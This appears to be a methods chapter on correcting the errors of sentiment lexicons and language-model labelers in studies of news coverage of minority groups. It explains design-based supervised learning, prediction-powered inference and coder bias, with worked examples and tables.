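Masking and neutral lexicon entries remove only the errors a researcher thinks to look for. A researcher can instead leave the tool as it is and measure its error. People score a random sample of the articles about each group, and the researcher uses the average difference between their scores and the tool's to correct the result for the whole collection. This works even for a commercial service that outsiders can't inspect, and the researcher doesn't need to know which words caused the error.

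### Why a tool needs checking on the articles it scores

Researchers often skip human coding because a tool's makers have already tested it, usually on other kinds of text. Chan and colleagues showed how much a study's result can then depend on the choice of lexicon. They used eight published lexicons to compute 37 scores for every *New York Times* article from June 1980 to January 2006, 2,246,177 in all. The correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067 between pairs of scores for positive language and 0.096 between pairs for negative language. This is partly to be expected, since ten of the 37 scores count moral language. But even the NRC lexicon's count of positive words and ANEW's pleasantness ratings were negatively correlated.

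Chan and colleagues then used every score to test the same hypothesis, that unusually positive or negative news precedes unusually high or low approval ratings for the president. Nine scores gave a statistically significant result and 28 did not, so a researcher could have reported either conclusion by picking a suitable lexicon. Six of the nine were raw word counts, not divided by article length. When Chan and colleagues divided them by length, only one remained significant. Its word list consists almost entirely of words for war and violence, so the score probably tracked how much conflict was in the news.

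A second lexicon can't replace human coding as a check on the first. Chan and colleagues advise against validating one lexicon with another because the two can agree for an irrelevant reason, such as article length. Both lexicons can also contain the same faulty entry for a group's name.

*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes, 2021) compared the main methods on Dutch headlines about the economy. The published dataset, *ecosent*, contains 6,322 headlines labeled negative, neutral or positive, some of them set aside for testing. Trained coders and crowdworkers did best, followed by classifiers, with neural networks ahead of simpler ones. No lexicon came close to acceptable accuracy. Headlines are a hard test for lexicons because many contain no listed word. But *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues) also found that ready-made tools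 agreed poorly with human coders, and with one another, on Dutch economic news.

Öhman (2021) defends lexicons in *The Validity of Lexicon-based Sentiment Analysis in Interdisciplinary Research*, arguing that they work well for larger units of text, where a mistake about one sentence matters less. This is true of random mistakes but not of errors that recur whenever an article names a group.

Labels from language models need the same check. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, had three models label 10,000 French headlines for charged wording, then trained classifiers on the majority labels and applied them to 902,111 headlines. Two people with no connection to the project coded 499 of the labeled headlines without seeing the models' labels. The last column below shows the number of headlines the models flagged divided by the number the people flagged.

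| Kind of wording | Human-flagged headlines that the models also flagged | Model-flagged headlines that the people also flagged | Models' count relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded vocabulary | 95% | 64% | 1.5 |
| Blame | 81% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Threat | 86% | 42% | 2.0 |
| Headline posed as a question | 91% | 82% | 1.1 |

The models missed few of the threatening headlines, but they labeled twice as many headlines threatening as the human coders did. Sobhy made the classifiers stricter to reduce false alarms, but judged false alarms against the models' labels, so this could not correct for the headlines the models had wrongly flagged.

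### Checking each group separately

Headlines that mentioned Jews, Muslims or the far right had the highest rates of charged wording in Sobhy's results. The table combines headlines on all subjects, so it can't show whether the models more readily labelled a headline as threatening when it was about Muslims than when it was about trade unions. If they did, part of the difference in rates between those groups comes from the models.

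A single accuracy figure can hide a serious error rate on articles about a small group. Suppose a researcher hand-codes 1,000 articles, of which 900 are about the majority and 100 about a minority. If the tool labels 90 percent of the majority articles correctly but only 60 percent of the minority articles, its overall accuracy is still (810 + 60) / 1,000 = 87 percent.

A tool can be equally accurate for both groups and still distort the comparison between them. It might label 85 percent of the articles about each group correctly, but all its mistakes for group A might be neutral articles labeled negative, and all its mistakes for group B negative articles labeled neutral. The share of negative articles would then be 15 percentage points too high for A and 15 points too low for B, a 30-point error in the gap between the groups. The researcher therefore needs the average difference between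 human and tool scores in each group, including whether it is positive or negative.

Coders should also note whether each article is about the group, because search terms sometimes match articles that aren't. Sobhy found that for nine of twelve groups, at least 83 percent of the headlines matched by the group's word list did mention the group. For Jews the figure was 70 percent, so about three in ten of the matched headlines did not mention them.

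### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, turned this kind of check into a general correction, which they call design-based supervised learning. It has five steps:

1. The researcher decides how likely each article is to be selected for hand coding, draws the sample at random and records the probabilities.
2. Experts score the selected articles.
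3. A model learns to predict the expert's score from the tool's score and other facts about the article, such as the newspaper and the group. The researcher splits the collection into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no article influences its own prediction.
4. The program computes a corrected score for every article.
5. The researcher uses the corrected scores in the comparison or regression.

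The corrected score is

corrected score = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted score, Y is the expert's score, π is the article's probability of selection, and R is 1 if an expert coded the article and 0 if not. An uncoded article keeps its predicted score. For a coded article, the formula multiplies the prediction error by 1/π, because the article represents many similar ones.

Suppose an article has a predicted score of −0.5, an expert would give it −0.2, and its chance of selection is 1 in 100. If the expert codes it, its corrected score is −0.5 + 100 × 0.3 = 29.5, and otherwise it stays at −0.5. Although neither number is a sensible score for the article, their average over the possible samples is 0.01 × 29.5 + 0.99 × (−0.5) = −0.2, which is the expert's score. The prediction cancels out of this average, however biased it is. A poor tool therefore makes the final estimate less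 precise but does not bias it, at least in a reasonably large sample.

The cancellation requires that the researcher know every article's probability of selection and that none be zero. The probabilities can differ, because the formula accounts for the difference. In Bleich and van der Veen's American collection, articles about Muslims outnumber those about Hindus by twelve to one. If a researcher drew 400 at random from each group, the probability of selection would be about 0.0017 for an article about Muslims and 0.0204 for one about Hindus. This lets a researcher code enough articles about a small group without coding thousands about a large one.

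Common shortcuts break the condition. Coding whatever the archive lists first leaves the probabilities unknown, and coding only broadsheets gives every tabloid article a probability of zero. Dropping articles on which coders disagree has a similar effect, because it excludes the difficult ones. When comparing people with models, Sobhy excluded headlines on which coders disagreed, keeping between 383 and 488 of the 499, depending on the kind of wording. This makes agreement look better than it is. For a correction, keeping every sampled article and averaging the coders' scores is safer.

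Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 sets of texts that people had already labeled, so they knew the right answers. For 17 of these sets, they used labels from a language model and 100 human labels to estimate what share of texts belonged to a category. The table shows four of the 17. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true share about 95 percent of the time.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Intervals containing the truth, model alone | Intervals containing the truth, corrected | Typical error, 100 human labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
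|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 1% | 96% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70% | 67% | 94% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Toxicity | 57% | 0% | 95% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Hate speech | 36% | 17% | 94% | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |

The model was most accurate for misinformation, yet its estimate of the share was off by 9 points and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. After the correction, all four sets of intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The last two columns show that combining the 100 human labels with an accurate model noticeably reduced the typical error compared with averaging the human labels alone, while a poor model hardly helped.

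These tests used Flan-UL2, an old model, and current models make fewer mistakes. But estimates based on more accurate labels still need correction. In a simulated regression with labels that were 90 percent accurate, the uncorrected 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

The method needs the complete collection at the start, so it can't correct scores for newspapers that the researcher hasn't obtained yet. It also treats sentiment as the outcome, so a study that uses sentiment as a cause needs a different correction.

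Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a closely related method, which they describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For a simple average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives its formula as the sum of two parts:

corrected average = average tool score + average of (human score − tool score) in the coded sample

The two methods give nearly the same result when every article in a group has the same chance of selection and the tool's own score is used as the prediction. In this case, the estimate can be worked out by hand.

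### A worked example

Suppose a tool gives articles about group A an average score of −0.50 and articles about group B an average of −0.10. The researcher has people score a random sample from each group, on the same scale. On average, their scores are 0.25 higher than the tool's for group A and 0.05 higher for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's average | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
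| Human score minus tool's score | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Corrected average | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The tool's error accounted for half of the original gap. If a researcher had combined two equally large samples and calculated one correction for both groups, the correction would have added 0.15 to each average and left the gap at −0.40.

The effect of the correction depends on whether the coders score tone or attitude toward the group. If they score tone, it removes errors such as those caused by a negative lexicon entry for the group's name. If they score attitude, it also removes the difference between tone and attitude. The coding instructions therefore have to specify which one to score.

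The corrected gap is uncertain because it depends on a sample. The tool's own averages add almost nothing to this uncertainty if the collection is large. With n coded articles per group, the standard error is

standard error of the gap = √(s² / n + s² / n) = s × √(2 / n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between human and tool scores. The table assumes that s is 0.5 in both groups.

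| Coded articles per group | Standard error | 95 percent confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.14 | −0.48 to 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.07 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| 400 | 0.035 | −0.27 to −0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.018 | −0.23 to −0.17 |

With 25 articles per group, the researcher can't tell whether there is a gap, and with 100 they can conclude that there probably is one but not how large it is. Halving the interval requires four times as much coding, and scoring another million articles with the tool would not narrow it. To study change over time, a researcher needs coded articles from each period, because the tool's error may change along with the vocabulary.

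Using the tool can still save a lot of work. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 across articles, a comparison using only those scores would need (0.8 / 0.5)² = 2.56 times as many coded articles for the same precision.

With a bad tool, though, the simple correction can be worse than ignoring the tool. If human and tool scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, then

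s = σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

The value of s is smaller than σ only if the correlation r is above 0.5. With σ = 0.8 and r = 0.3, s is 0.95, so the tool adds more noise than it removes.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the tool a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states the formula, which for one group's average is

corrected average = λ × average tool score + average of (human score − λ × tool score)

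If λ is 1, the estimate is the simple correction, and if λ is 0, it uses only the human scores. Any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the best weight makes it at least as precise as the human scores alone. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is also 0.3. It reduces the standard deviation from 0.95 under the simple correction to 0.76, slightly below the 0.8 for human scores alone.

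### When the coders are biased

All of these corrections treat the human score as the truth. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in it. If coders are themselves prejudiced against a group, the correction replaces the tool's bias with theirs:

corrected gap ≈ true gap + (coders' bias for A − coders' bias for B)

Suppose the coders in the worked example scored articles about group A 0.10 too low and articles about group B correctly. The true gap would then be −0.10, not −0.20, and coding more articles would not correct this error.

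Coders respond to names. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which coders read the same sentence about immigration as favourable when it came from a left-wing party and as hostile when it came from the populist right. It also cites evidence that coders' race and gender affect how they label hate speech.

Their own experiments, with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States, tested whether hiding the party's name helps. Participants judged what position a party took in a short sentence. Some sentences were clear, such as one saying that immigration should be made more difficult, and others were vague, such as one saying only that many immigrants are crossing the border. Half the participants saw the party's name and half saw "X".

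People nearly always judged the clear sentences correctly. With vague ones, they usually inferred a position the sentence did not state. Their own politics had small and inconsistent effects. Dutch participants far from the party politically did about 10 percentage points better on vague sentences than those close to it. Americans far from the party did about 5 points worse, by a looser definition of a correct answer.

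Masking the party did not reduce the influence of participants' politics in either country. In an additional analysis, people inferred a position in 85 percent of vague sentences when the party was shown and 80 percent when it was masked. But on immigration, the topic closest to coverage of minorities, masking made people more likely to infer a position and did not make their answers more accurate.

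These experiments hid the speaker, not the group under discussion, so they are only indirect evidence about coders who read articles on Muslims or gay people. A researcher could use the same design for a direct test by giving half of the coders an article about a Muslim charity and the other half the same article about a Christian one. Since each coder would see only one version, no coder could deliberately score the two versions alike. A consistent difference in scores would measure the coders' bias, just as a substitution test measures a tool's.

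Masked articles can also serve as a check in the main study. If a second team codes part of the sample with the group's name hidden and finds a smaller gap than the first team did, either the name influenced the first team or masking hid some real hostility. Reading the articles on which the teams differ most can help tell which.

Another safeguard is to include coders who belong to the minority group. They may notice a hostile allusion that others miss, but they may also read hostility into a neutral sentence. Their scores aren't automatically correct, but a study that relies only on outsiders can't test whether coders' group membership affects the scores. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that crowdworkers tend to be younger and more liberal than the general public, and that coders with similar views can agree closely and still be wrong. They recommend recording coders' characteristics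 and keeping their disagreements in the data instead of reducing them to a majority vote.

High agreement is also weak evidence of reliable coding if the coders reached it by discussion. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two coders labeled how 100 news articles framed their subject. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance level, 1 for perfect), was 0.57 in the first round. It rose to 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and recoded those articles separately. The discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, or one coder may have persuaded the other. Readers can judge the agreement better when a study reports both figures, as this one does. One of the two coders then labeled another 400 articles alone to train classifiers, so those labels reflect only one person's judgment.

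Replacing the coders with language models would not avoid the problem. Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, found that a model guessed American politicians' parties from their tweets more accurately than people did. But those guesses could be checked against the politicians' known parties, and there is no such record of an article's attitude toward Muslims. Using several models doesn't solve this either, because models trained on much the same text can share the same errors, as Sobhy warns.

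The most useful way to report disagreement is to give the corrected gap for each coder or group of coders. Suppose Muslim coders' scores give a gap of −0.30 and other coders' scores give −0.15. Both groups of coders find worse coverage of group A, but the size of the gap depends on who did the coding. A study that published only the average, −0.225, would hide a difference that may be larger than its sampling error.
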